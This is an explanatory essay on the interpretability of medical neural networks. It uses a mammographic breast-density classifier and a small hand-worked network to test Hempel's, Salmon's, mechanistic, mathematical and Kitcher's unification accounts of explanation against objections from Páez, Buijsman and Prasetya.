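# Whether neural networks can be explained, and what interpretability means in medical AI

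## Neural networks in medicine and the disputed words

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, similar calculations. In medicine, the input may encode the pixels of an X-ray or the words of a clinical note, and the output may represent a diagnosis, a risk or the next word of a summary. Hospitals now use these networks in scanners, image-reading software and patient records. Clinicians usually cannot follow the calculation behind an output, and researchers, doctors and regulators have argued for roughly a decade over whether anyone can explain it.

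Some of that argument is about facts about networks, but a surprising amount is about what words mean. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) takes the unusual position that neural networks are already explainable by the ordinary standards of the philosophy of science, and that the difficulty is in understanding the explanations. To judge that claim, a reader needs some idea of what a network does.

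### How a network computes

A neural network consists of nodes in layers. The first layer holds the input and the last gives the output. Each node beyond the first layer multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and puts the sum through a nonlinear step. A common step replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums alone. Without the nonlinear step, each output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, however many layers the network had.

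A network small enough to check by hand shows all of this. Take two measurements on a patient, a and b, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle layer has two nodes, h1 and h2, and the output is a score, s:

- h1 = max(0, 2a + b − 1)
- h2 = max(0, b − a)
- s = 1.5·h1 − h2

The network flags the patient when the score s exceeds 0.5. For a patient with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the sum at the first node is 1.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, which is positive, so it passes through unchanged. The sum at the second node is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which the nonlinear step turns into 0. The score is 1.5 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.9, so the network flags the patient.

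The weights in this example (the 2, the 1.5 and so on) are there for easy arithmetic, but nobody picks the weights in a real network. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of the philosophical literature, contrasts machine learning systems with older, rule-based programs. The creators of a rule-based program fully determine its predictions, while the creators of a machine learning system specify only how it learns to make them. In the dominant method, supervised learning, engineers collect examples that already carry the right answer, or label. They start with arbitrary weights, run the examples through the network and measure how far the outputs fall from the labels. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process is repeated a great many times. People choose the number of layers, the examples and the measure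 of error, but when someone asks why a particular weight has its value, there is no designer's reason to look up.

Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat its calculation exactly, as with the patient above. But Beisbart and Räz point out that scientists who know all of a real network's parameters still cannot easily match the activity of its nodes to features that people recognise in the data. This is usually called opacity, meaning that a given person cannot follow the system's workings even with every number available.

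### A classifier for breast density

Erasmus and colleagues test their ideas on a real system that Lehman, Yala and colleagues built to grade breast density on mammograms (*Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*, 2019). Dense tissue, which contains more gland and fibre and less fat, raises the risk of breast cancer and can hide a tumour on the image. Radiologists grade density by eye into four standard categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. They often disagree on the grade, but many US states require clinics to tell women when their breasts are dense.

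The classifier is a ResNet-18, a common design for sorting images, with 18 layers and about 11 million weights. The first 17 layers are convolutional: each slides small grids of weights across the image and records how strongly each patch matches them. The final layer combines the results into one number per category, and the system reports the category with the highest number. Lehman and colleagues trained it on 41,479 mammograms from 27,684 women, each with the grade a radiologist had originally given it. On 8,677 further mammograms, the classifier matched the radiologist's grade 77% of the time across the four categories, and 87% of the time when choosing only between dense and non-dense. Massachusetts General Hospital put it into routine use in 2018. On 10,763 mammograms there, agreement was 90% across the four categories and 94% between dense and non-dense.

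The 77% from the test and the 90% from the clinic measure different things. In the test, radiologists had graded the images years before the classifier existed. In the clinic, according to MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*, radiologists opened each scan with the classifier's grade already attached and then accepted or rejected it. A radiologist who hesitates between two neighbouring categories has little reason to overrule the grade on the screen. In a smaller experiment, five radiologists graded 500 of the test images without seeing the classifier's grades, which the team then compared with the radiologists' consensus. On the kappa scale, where 1 means perfect agreement, the classifier scored 0.67 in the original test, 0.78 against this consensus and 0.85 in the clinic. Part of the gain may come from more consistent human grading and part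 from radiologists seeing the classifier's grade first, but the two effects can't be separated using these figures.

Later evidence suggests that the classifier changed the grades radiologists recorded. In *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density*, Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues (2022) compared 85,124 mammograms from 2017 and 2019 at three sites, two of which had adopted the classifier in between. The odds that a mammogram was graded "dense" fell by 7% and 19% at those two sites and rose by 13% at the third. Because there were only three sites and no random assignment, other local changes could have contributed. The figures also don't show whether the new grades were better. The 77% and 90% figures have a similar limit because they measure agreement with radiologists, whose grading is subjective. Constance Lehman, who led the original study, similarly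 said in RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density* that a radiologist's rejection of the classifier's grade does not prove the classifier wrong.

This classifier is now old, but the task is still hard. In *Head-to-head comparisons of breast density assessment models using deep learning*, Anant, Hernández López and colleagues (2026) trained three widely used network designs on images from their own hospital network. The models reached between 70% and 73% accuracy across the four categories, and most errors were between neighbouring categories. The images differ from Lehman's, so these results can't be used to rank the models against the earlier classifier. Anant and colleagues also note that grading by eye remains the most common method in clinics.

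Elsewhere networks have spread quickly. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 authorizations of AI-enabled devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to June 2026, including a record 335 in 2025. About three quarters fall under radiology. The devices mark suspicious findings on images, sharpen the images, detect irregular heartbeats or estimate risks. The count covers every kind of AI, not only neural networks, and it records permission to sell rather than daily use. Many of the newer products still sort or mark images, as Lehman's classifier does, but some start from a foundation model, a large network that engineers first train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool of this type in September 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA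 Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026).

The other large change is the use of neural networks for text. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of physicians said they use AI at work, double the share in 2023. They use it mostly for documentation and summaries. Large language models, which are networks that write by predicting one piece of text after another, do much of this work. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes one that a European university hospital built into its record system. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it. The model has about 235 billion weights, roughly twenty thousand times as many as the density classifier.

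### Explainable, interpretable, understandable

Whether the density classifier is interpretable depends heavily on the definition used, and Beisbart and Räz quote several. Biran and Cotton (2017) call a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations, either by introspection or through a produced explanation. For Gilpin and colleagues (2018), the goal of interpretability is to describe a system's internals in a way that humans can understand.

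In *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026) found no clear consensus in the literature on how to define the two words. They report a definition by Linardatos and colleagues that instead uses *explainability* for a model's internal logic and mechanics. *Interpretability* then refers to the intuition behind the outputs, meaning how easily a person can see which inputs cause which results. A researcher who works out what the classifier's ninth layer does and describes it in plain words has therefore made progress on interpretability by Gilpin's definition and on explainability by Linardatos's.

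In their review, Ebraheem and colleagues call a model interpretable when it is transparent by nature, as a decision tree is. They use "explainability" to mean producing extra information about the decisions of any model. Erasmus and colleagues instead define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to get a second, more understandable explanation.

The difference shows up when someone adds a heat map to the density classifier, colouring the pixels that most affected its grade. Ebraheem and colleagues would say the classifier is not interpretable and the heat map provides the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues would say the grade already had an explanation before anyone drew the map, which is an interpretation of that explanation. The two groups could appear to contradict each other even if they agreed on every fact about the network.

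Beisbart and Räz object to the second of these usages. They find the line between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative", and would rather treat the words as equivalent and define both in terms of understanding. They argue that computer scientists work hard for explainability, which suggests that not every network is automatically explainable. They also argue that people who try to make a model interpretable usually want to understand the model, not to improve an explanation they already have. This seems right as a description of how people talk. Still, separate words are useful because they distinguish whether an explanation exists from whether a particular person can use it, and these questions can have different answers. Beisbart and Räz concede that the words are not what ultimately matters.

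From here on, then, the three words have fixed senses, close to those of Erasmus and colleagues:

- An output is **explainable** if it has an explanation, whether or not anyone finds that explanation easy to follow.
- An explanation is **understandable** to a given person who can grasp it and use it. One that serves an engineer may be useless to a radiologist or a patient.
- **Interpretation** means turning one explanation into another that is more understandable, and whatever is open to this is **interpretable**.

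Many authors mean something else by "interpretable", and where they do, this report gives their meaning beside the word. A reader can use this vocabulary without accepting the thesis that came with it, and can still deny that a list of 11 million weights explains anything.

### Accuracy against explainability

The confusion over words matters more because a practical belief rests on it. Erasmus and colleagues use the term "accuracy-explainability trade-off" for the belief that the more accurate an AI system is, the less explainable it is. Ebraheem and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between accuracy and *interpretability*, by which they mean built-in transparency. They write that decision trees and similar models are more transparent, but networks with many layers consistently perform better. Researchers have used medical data to test whether the trade-off holds.

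Many medical problems are so complicated that high accuracy seems to take a highly complex network. If complex networks are less explainable, and if nobody can assess whether a system deserves trust without an explanation, as is commonly thought, then the more accurate a system is, the less anyone can tell whether to trust it. Erasmus and colleagues find that unintuitive, since accuracy ought to count in a system's favour. For example, if a hospital replaced the density classifier with a far larger network that agreed with expert panels 95% of the time, then by this argument it would gain accuracy but lose its grounds for relying on the system.

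There is strictly no contradiction here, because a system can deserve more trust while offering fewer ways to check that it does, much as a specialist can be more reliable than a generalist and harder for an outsider to question. The inference from "no explanation" to "no way to assess" is the weaker step. The 77% figure for the density classifier is an assessment of a sort, and nobody had to examine the model's weights to obtain it. It is reasonable to worry about how well such a figure applies to a patient unlike those in the test set.

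Some writers on medical AI would give up accuracy for simpler models. Others, including researchers in an "explainable AI" programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, set out to make complex systems more explainable. The philosopher Alex London argues that human decision makers pose similar problems, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones.

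Erasmus and colleagues dispute the middle step, from complexity to a loss of explainability. They argue that a more complex network has an explanation that is harder to understand, and that people have mistaken this for having no explanation. Their argument needs an account of explanation that does not require anyone to understand the explanation. They draw on four well-known models of explanation from the philosophy of science and claim that the density classifier's outputs fit all four.

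## Applying four models of scientific explanation to a network's output

Each of the four models that Erasmus and colleagues use has an *explanandum*, the thing that needs explaining, and an *explanans*, the set of statements or parts that explain it. The models differ over what the explanans may contain and how it must connect to the explanandum. For the density classifier, the explanandum is the grade it gives one mammogram, such as "dense". An explanation of that grade would be just as good if the grade were wrong, because it explains the classifier's output, not the breast's actual density.

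### Deduction from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) sets out the oldest of the four models. It begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury. It then rises because the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass. This explanation combines particular conditions (the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is now in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury respond to heat, which together entail that the column will drop and then rise. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from *nomos*, the Greek word for law.

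Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions:

- The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
- The explanans has empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it.
- Every statement in the explanans is true.

They considered replacing the last condition, that the explanans be true, with the weaker condition that the evidence strongly support it. But then an account could be a correct explanation until new evidence came in, and stop being one afterward. They thought it more natural to say that such an account had never been correct. The requirement of truth is now usually called factivity, and much of the dispute over neural networks concerns this requirement.

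The small network that flags a patient when the score s exceeds 0.5 fits this pattern easily:

1. For every patient, h1 = max(0, 2a + b − 1).
2. For every patient, h2 = max(0, b − a).
3. For every patient, s = 1.5·h1 − h2.
4. The network flags every patient whose score exceeds 0.5, and nobody else.
5. This patient has a = 0.6 and b = 0.4.
6. From 1 and 5, h1 = 0.6.
7. From 2 and 5, h2 = 0.
8. From 3, 6 and 7, s = 0.9.
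9. From 4 and 8, the network flags this patient.

Lines 1 to 4 take the place of the laws, line 5 gives the particular conditions, and line 9 is the explanandum. Erasmus and colleagues propose a much larger explanation of the same form for the density classifier. The explanans would list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the mammogram, and the rule that the system reports the most probable category. The grade then follows by arithmetic. Nobody would write all this out, and Erasmus and colleagues offer only what Hempel called an explanation sketch, an outline that someone could fill in.

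The philosopher Andrés Páez rejects the whole approach. In *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), he argues that the claim that networks are explainable is "either trivial or false". The claim is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever causes or states produced the output, known or unknown, because every output has some. The claim is false if it means that someone can always describe those causes or states truthfully.

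Erasmus and colleagues discuss the view that explanations are physical things in the world rather than descriptions. They point out that this view would make networks explainable in a trivial sense, just because they exist, while people who call for explainable AI are asking for something else. So Erasmus and colleagues' claim that networks can be explained has to be about descriptions, and it depends on whether anyone can produce a true one.

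### Whether anyone can know the weights

Páez thinks nobody can, because there is no direct access to a network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output. His argument relies on identifiability. A model is identifiable if a large enough training set would rule out every setting of its weights except one. Neural networks generally are not identifiable.

In the small network, for example, swapping h1 and h2 along with their connections leaves every patient's score unchanged. So does changing h1 to max(0, 4a + 2b − 2) and reducing its weight in the score from 1.5 to 0.75. Nobody could distinguish these versions using data on patients and their scores, however much data they had. Páez concludes that nobody can verify which of the many equivalent models produced a given output, so nobody can give a true description of how that output was produced.

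The owner of a network doesn't need to infer its weights from data, although the point about such inference is sound. Engineers saved the weights in a file after training, and the program loads that file before it grades anything. Anyone with the file can read that the weight from a to h1 is 2. Engineers can also print the value of any node during a calculation.

Páez is right that a truthful description is not always available to everyone who relies on the output. A hospital that buys a closed product doesn't have the weights file. It sees only inputs and outputs, and the vendor may change the weights in an update, so the hospital can't write the deduction, although the vendor can. This limit comes more from commercial arrangements than from anything about neural networks.

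He also objects that even someone who can see all the weights cannot make sense of how they relate to the inputs, because the effect of one input depends on the others. Raising b by 0.1 adds 0.15 to the score of the patient above, but for a patient with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, it lowers the score by 0.1. The deduction is still valid for both patients, and Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions do not require it to be easy for a person to follow. Páez agrees with Erasmus and colleagues about these facts but disagrees with them about whether the word "explanation" still applies.

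### Whether a network's equations are laws

The objection about laws is harder to answer. Hempel wrote that a statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts is not a law. Páez argues that a description of a trained network is such a list, in which one weight is 2, another is 1.5, and so on for 11 million entries. "There is nothing general in a trained ML [machine learning] model," he writes.

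Hempel and Oppenheim illustrate the problem with a basket of apples. Suppose every apple in a basket at a certain time is red. The sentence "every apple in this basket is red" is then true and has the form of a general statement, but nobody would use it to explain why one of the apples is red. It covers a limited set of objects and names a particular basket.

A network's equations are not much like this. Each weight is a particular fact, but line 1 of the deduction gives the value of h1 for every possible pair of measurements, including pairs that no patient has had yet. A green apple would not turn red if someone dropped it into the basket, whereas the network would give a new patient the score that the equations specify. Earlier in the chapter, Páez himself describes trained models as having "infinitely many input-output pairs" and as "akin to a law of nature", which is hard to reconcile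 with there being nothing general in them.

Páez also argues that there can be no deterministic law from inputs to outputs, because no class of inputs leads to the correct decision every time. But the explanandum is the decision the network made, whether or not it was correct. Some systems include a random step and can give different outputs for the same input. A classifier with fixed weights normally doesn't, and Páez himself says, in discussing statistical explanation, that a trained model "does not behave stochastically".

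The rest of the objection is that lines 1 to 4 are about one particular thing, this network. Hempel and Oppenheim allow such laws. They count a true general statement about how bodies fall on the moon as a "derivative" law, even though it names a particular object, because it follows from more comprehensive laws. They are even willing to consider as lawlike the statement that all sixteen ice cubes in the tray of a certain refrigerator are colder than 10 degrees.

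The network's equations might derive from physics. Given how engineers built the chip and what they stored in it, the laws of electronics ensure that the machine behaves as lines 1 to 4 describe. The equations would then resemble the statement about the ice cubes. This reading seems reasonable, although the equations would hold only as long as the machine worked properly, and nobody has written out the derivation. Alternatively, "this network" might simply mean the mathematical function with these weights. Lines 1 to 3 would then be true by definition, and no experiment could count against them. Hempel and Oppenheim would not accept this, since they require the laws in an explanation, taken together, to have factual content.

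So the equations are at best minor laws about one machine. How serious that is depends on how strictly one defines a law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* reports that no account of what makes something a law has won general acceptance. It adds that biology relies on generalisations with exceptions. Under Mendel's law of segregation, for example, each of an organism's two versions of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sex cell, but some versions end up in more than half of them. A definition strict enough to exclude line 1 would probably exclude a lot of biology too.

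### Valid deductions that fail to explain

Even if the equations count as laws, the deduction might not explain anything. Páez notes in a footnote that philosophers now regard Hempel's models as of only historical interest. They do so because of counterexamples from the late 1950s and 1960s, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon collected in a history of the subject.

The best-known counterexample is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole on level ground casts a 10-metre shadow. One can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the position of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this seems to explain the length. But one can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. This second deduction meets the same conditions, yet few people would say that the shadow explains the height.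 Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, suggests that the difference is that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round.

The same thing happens with the small network. Suppose someone knows that a patient has b = 0.4 and a score of 0.9, but has lost the other measurement. Lines 1 to 3 then entail that a = 0.6. The deduction is valid and its premises are true, but the network's score doesn't explain the patient's measurement. The deduction from measurements to score runs in the right direction, but both deductions meet the deductive-nomological model's conditions, so meeting them can't be enough to make either one an explanation.

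The other famous case is hexed salt, which Erasmus and colleagues discuss and trace to Kyburg. Someone casts a dissolving spell on a spoonful of table salt and stirs it into water. All table salt under such a spell dissolves in water, and this salt is under the spell, so it dissolves. The general statement has no exceptions and the argument is valid, but the spell doesn't make the salt dissolve.

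Erasmus and colleagues reply that an explanation containing irrelevant material is worse but still an explanation, as long as its premises are true. Someone who claimed that *only* hexed salt dissolves would have no explanation, because that premise is false. They add that the complexity of an accurate network "is not irrelevant in this way".

That seems right about the network as a whole, but less clearly right about a single output. For the patient in the deduction, h2 is zero, so its weight in the score, −1, could have been −5 or +100 without changing the result. The patient would also still be flagged with any weight on h1 above about 0.83. The deduction needs a value for each weight, but it doesn't show how much each value matters. Zeros like this are common in networks of the classifier's type, so a complete list of its weights would include many that made no difference to a given mammogram's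 grade.

The network's idle weights are not quite as bad as the spell, because the −1 does matter for other patients, including the one with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, while the spell makes no difference to any salt. But in both cases the deduction doesn't separate the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones. Salmon concludes from Bromberger's work that an adequate explanation has to provide information that makes a difference to whether the event occurs. A list of all the weights contains that information, but someone still has to find it.

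### Statistical explanation

Many scientific laws only give probabilities, and Hempel developed a second model, the inductive-statistical model, for these. He published a first version in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) and a much improved one in 1965. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of John Jones, who recovers from a streptococcus infection. The explanans is that people who take penicillin for such an infection very probably recover, and that Jones took penicillin. Jones's recovery doesn't follow deductively from this, but it is likely, which is enough to explain it in Hempel's model. If people who took penicillin had only a low probability of recovering, Jones's taking it would not explain his recovery.

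Erasmus and colleagues use this model to explain why the density classifier's grades are usually accurate, rather than to explain a single grade. Details of the training process serve as the statistical laws, and facts about the training mammograms serve as the particular conditions. Together they make it probable that the grades will match experts' grades.

Páez objects that this changes the subject, since Hempel's statistical model was for individual events such as Jones's recovery. He also finds it unclear how details about training could be statistical laws, and Erasmus and colleagues don't give an example. If the law is only that the classifier usually gets the answer right, it only restates that the classifier is reliable. Páez compares it to saying that a reliable cat-identifying model will very probably identify a cat in a picture of a cat.

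He is mostly right about this. But "people who take penicillin usually recover" is also a bare statement of reliability, and it satisfies Hempel's model, so the emptiness comes partly from the model itself and not from applying it to networks. A better version would need a generalisation about many networks. If researchers trained a hundred networks of this design on tens of thousands of graded mammograms each, and nearly all of them agreed with radiologists on about three quarters of new images, that would be a real statistical regularity, and it would help explain why Lehman's classifier scored 77% in its test. Erasmus and colleagues cite no such regularity, and it would not explain why the classifier called one particular mammogram dense.

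### Causes and mechanisms

The flagpole example suggests that causation was missing, and Salmon added it in his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*. Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, judged the book the most interesting general account of explanation since Hempel's. For Salmon, to explain an event is to show how it fits into the world's causal structure, which consists of causal processes and causal interactions. A causal process carries a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time. A moving ball is a causal process because a scratch on it travels with it. A moving shadow is not, since a dent made in its outline as it crosses a stone does not travel on with the shadow. A causal interaction happens when two processes meet and change each other. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of noise cancellation, in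 which two sound waves (the processes) interfere with each other (the interaction).

In their account of the density classifier, feeding in the mammogram and running the convolutions of each layer are causal processes, and the signals between nodes are causal interactions. Páez calls this description "purely analogical", because the nodes pass numbers to each other and numbers don't physically interact. He accepts that real causes operate in the computer's circuits, but argues that nobody could match them to the mathematical operations in the hidden layers. He cites Juan Durán's point that each run of a program uses a different set of physical parts.

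A running program is a physical process, however. The weights and pixel values exist in the machine as electrical states, which the chip's circuits combine to produce further states. If a fault changes one of these states during a run, the change carries forward into later values and may alter the grade. This is very close to what Salmon meant by transmitting a mark. Matching physical states to mathematical operations is also routine. The software has to keep track of which memory location holds which number to run, and programmers use debugging tools to read and change chosen values as it does. Durán's point also applies to cells, which use different ribosomes to make different copies of the same protein, yet biologists can still explain how cells make proteins.

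Páez is right about the vocabulary. The picture of nodes sending signals along connections comes from diagrams of the brain. A chip typically computes a whole layer through large blocks of multiplications and has no separate wire for each connection in the diagram. Erasmus and colleagues are therefore describing the calculation in causal language. A literal causal-mechanical explanation would describe the chip's electrical states and would be far longer than the list of weights.

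The last of the four models is less strict about detail. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is how a signal passes between nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical charge. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. A complete description has no gaps between stages, and Machamer and colleagues call a description with gaps a sketch.

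This new mechanist model avoids the problem with laws. Machamer and colleagues say that universal laws of nature have few, if any, applications in neurobiology and molecular biology, and that explanations there describe mechanisms instead. An explanation can also stop at parts that a given field treats as unproblematic, where descriptions "bottom out". This is why neurobiologists don't normally go down to quantum physics.

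For the density classifier, Erasmus and colleagues take the nodes and layers as entities and signalling as the activity. The mechanism starts with the image and the network's configuration and finishes with the grade. They say one could also describe it more coarsely, by inputs and outputs alone, or more finely, by its circuits. The coarse option doesn't really fit the model they are using, since Machamer and colleagues call it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by such things as its inputs, outputs and changes of state. The middle level, that of nodes and layers, is the sensible one. Engineers trying to explain a network's output don't usually look at transistors unless they suspect the hardware is broken.

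Páez replies that there is "no genuine mechanism to speak of", because this model identifies entities and activities by their physical properties and their place in space and time. Machamer and colleagues seem to have thought otherwise about programs. They say that an algorithm representing how a cell gets from DNA to protein becomes "an actual mechanism of a very different kind" once someone writes it in a programming language and runs it on hardware. This is a passing remark in a paper about biology, and it doesn't settle whether nodes are real parts of that mechanism or just a convenient way to describe it. But the remark makes it difficult to use their account to show that a running network has no mechanism.

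This model fits best of the four, because it needs no laws, gives explanations a direction and lets engineers stop at the level of nodes and layers. It is awkward for Erasmus and colleagues, who want an account of explanation that makes no reference to understanding, because Machamer and colleagues say that a complete description leaves no step unintelligible and makes the whole process intelligible to people in the field. Anyone can follow each step of a network's arithmetic, but it is much less clear that anyone finds the whole process intelligible.

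### Explanation as mathematics

Stefan Buijsman agrees with Páez that causal models don't strictly apply to networks, but doesn't conclude that networks are unexplainable. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that a network is an abstract mathematical object. Software is a specification, distinct from the many different machines that can carry it out. If a hardware fault makes a computer display the wrong number, the computer has failed to carry out the specification, but the network's own output is still the right number.

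On this view, explaining an output is more like explaining a mathematical result than a natural event. Buijsman adapts the philosopher James Woodward's idea that an explanation shows how one thing would have differed if another had, but drops the requirement that the dependence be causal. In the small network, if a had been 0.4 instead of 0.6, the score would have been 0.3 and the network would not have flagged the patient. This dependence is a property of the function, so it holds on any machine that runs it.

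This answers two of the earlier objections. Nobody expects an explanation in mathematics to include a law of nature, so it no longer matters whether line 1 is a law. Asking what would have been different also separates the weights that mattered from those that didn't. Changing the −1 would have made no difference to this patient's output, so we can leave it out of the explanation, just as we leave the spell out of the explanation of why the salt dissolved.

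The flagpole problem remains, because equations can be solved in either direction. Some philosophers of mathematics suggest that dependence runs only one way, since the input fixes the output while many different inputs could give the same output. Buijsman doesn't think this works for networks. Some tools calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, and they return a single answer for a given measure of distance, so one can also reason from output to input. He instead bases the direction of dependence on the order in which a program runs. The computer needs the input before it can calculate the output, and values in the first line of code can't depend on values in the last.

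That is a good answer, but it reintroduces causes. The order of execution is a fact about what machines do when they run the program, and Buijsman accepts that the direction of explanation here can rest on the causal order in those machines. So the mathematical and physical accounts seem to need each other, though they answer different questions. If a hospital wants to know why its screen showed "dense", the reason may be that a technician loaded the wrong weights file, which no study of the correct function would reveal. If the machine is working properly and the question is why this image gets this grade, examining its circuits helps little.

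Buijsman also describes a kind of explanation that isn't about any particular network. His example is a theorem about risk scores proved by Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose a disease is more common among women than men, and a test estimates each person's probability of having it. A hospital might want the estimates to be right on average for each sex, healthy women and healthy men to receive the same average estimate, and women and men with the disease to receive the same average estimate. Except in special cases, no test can meet all three requirements. If the hospital's network meets the first requirement but fails one or both of the others, the theorem explains why it can't meet all three. This explanation doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it would apply equally to any other network the hospital trained in its place.

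## Whether complexity can make a network unexplainable

Explaining one output of the small network that flags patients took nine lines. The same kind of explanation for the density classifier would run to millions of lines, and Erasmus and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to whether the classifier's output is explainable. They call their claim the indefeasibility thesis: adding complexity to an explanation never makes the phenomenon any less explainable. (A conclusion is defeasible if further information can overturn it.)

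They argue for the thesis one model at a time. In a deduction from laws, suppose someone replaces one law with several that together entail it. Everything that followed from the old premises still follows from the new ones. Line 1 of the small network's deduction was h1 = max(0, 2a + b − 1), and four smaller steps can replace it:

- p = 2a
- q = p + b
- r = q − 1
- h1 = max(0, r)

For the patient with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, these come to 1.2, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.6, so h1 has the same value as before. Someone could keep splitting steps until the deduction described how the chip adds individual binary digits. The deduction would then be thousands of lines long, but its conclusion would still follow.

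The argument about mechanisms is similar. If a biologist discovers another molecule involved in making a protein, the mechanism becomes more complicated and readers may find it harder to follow, but it is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues accept that a longer explanation can be worse, or even bad, and argue only that it is still an explanation.

Their argument is weakest for statistical explanation. Suppose John Jones's doctors discover that his streptococcus strain resists penicillin. Given that resistance, his recovery after taking penicillin was improbable. Erasmus and colleagues reply that a low probability makes an explanation less successful without making the phenomenon less explainable. But Hempel's model requires a high probability, so under that model the penicillin no longer explains the recovery. This problem hardly matters for a single output of a network with fixed weights,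 because that output follows deductively.

The thesis also can't show that a network's output had an explanation to begin with, because it compares a simple explanation of something with a more complicated explanation of the same thing. Whether the output had an explanation depends on how well the four models fit. But if the thesis is true, the fact that a network is very complex doesn't mean that nobody can explain it, and the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability relies on assuming that it does.

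### Explanation as unification

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya accepts the thesis for all four models but objects that Erasmus and colleagues left out a fifth, explanation as unification. The philosopher Philip Kitcher defended this model in *Explanatory Unification* in 1981 and worked it out in detail in a 1989 essay. According to Kitcher, science explains things by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument.

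An argument pattern is an argument with blanks, together with rules for filling them and a note of which lines are premises and which follow from them. Kitcher gives a line from genetics as an example: "Organisms homozygous for A develop P." A is a blank for the name of a gene variant, and P is a blank for the name of a trait. Prasetya's example is Newtonian mechanics, where the same pattern yields the orbit of a planet, the path of a projectile or the rise of the tides, depending on which masses, positions and velocities fill the blanks.

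A scientific community can derive some of its beliefs from others in many ways. Kitcher ranks a set of such derivations higher if it yields more conclusions, uses fewer patterns of argument, and uses stricter patterns. Strictness matters because almost any argument would fit a loose enough pattern. He calls the highest-ranking set the "explanatory store" and counts a derivation as an explanation only if it belongs to that set.

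Kitcher considers a city whose hospitals record about 1.04 boys for every girl over a century. A complete causal history of that ratio would cover every conception and pregnancy in the city, but Kitcher argues that we want none of this detail when we explain the ratio. The better explanation is that natural selection favours roughly equal numbers at reproductive age, and because more boys than girls die before then, slightly more boys have to be born. Listing a network's 11 million weights to explain what it does seems much like listing every pregnancy to explain the ratio.

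Prasetya applies the three criteria to the density classifier. Its patterns are strict, since only numbers that encode pixels may fill the blanks. But it only grades breast images, so its range of conclusions is narrow. It also has a huge number of premises, because they include every weight. Prasetya concludes that the classifier's outputs have no unifying explanation unless someone finds a smaller set of principles from which the weights follow. On this account, explanation comes in degrees and any exact cut-off would be arbitrary, but Prasetya thinks the classifier clearly falls short.

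In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply that a derivation from a less unifying set is still an explanation, though a less impressive one. They point out that Kitcher's store contains only deductive arguments, and that Prasetya has already accepted the thesis for deductions.

This reply doesn't answer Kitcher's view, on which a valid derivation explains only if it belongs to the set that unifies best. Without this restriction, the old counterexamples would count as explanations. We can validly deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow, or use the spell on some salt to deduce that it dissolves. Kitcher excludes these derivations because they belong to less unifying sets.

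The four-step version of line 1 shows how complexity can matter on Kitcher's account. It has more lines than the original, so it follows a different pattern, and if it yields no new conclusions, the best set will leave it out. The original nine lines would still explain the network's output, but the longer version would not count as an explanation. This conflicts with Erasmus and Brunet, who also claim that added complexity never turns an explanation into a non-explanation.

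Erasmus and Brunet also argue that unification is a property of theories, not of single explanations. Kitcher agrees that nobody can appreciate the worth of explanations one by one, but he uses the ranking of whole sets to decide which individual derivations explain, so the test still applies to single outputs. The more useful part of the argument concerns how much the theory of neural networks already unifies. Erasmus and Brunet note that the ResNet-18 design can sort images into more than 1,000 categories, and that gradient descent, which adjusts weights to reduce error, applies to many different systems.

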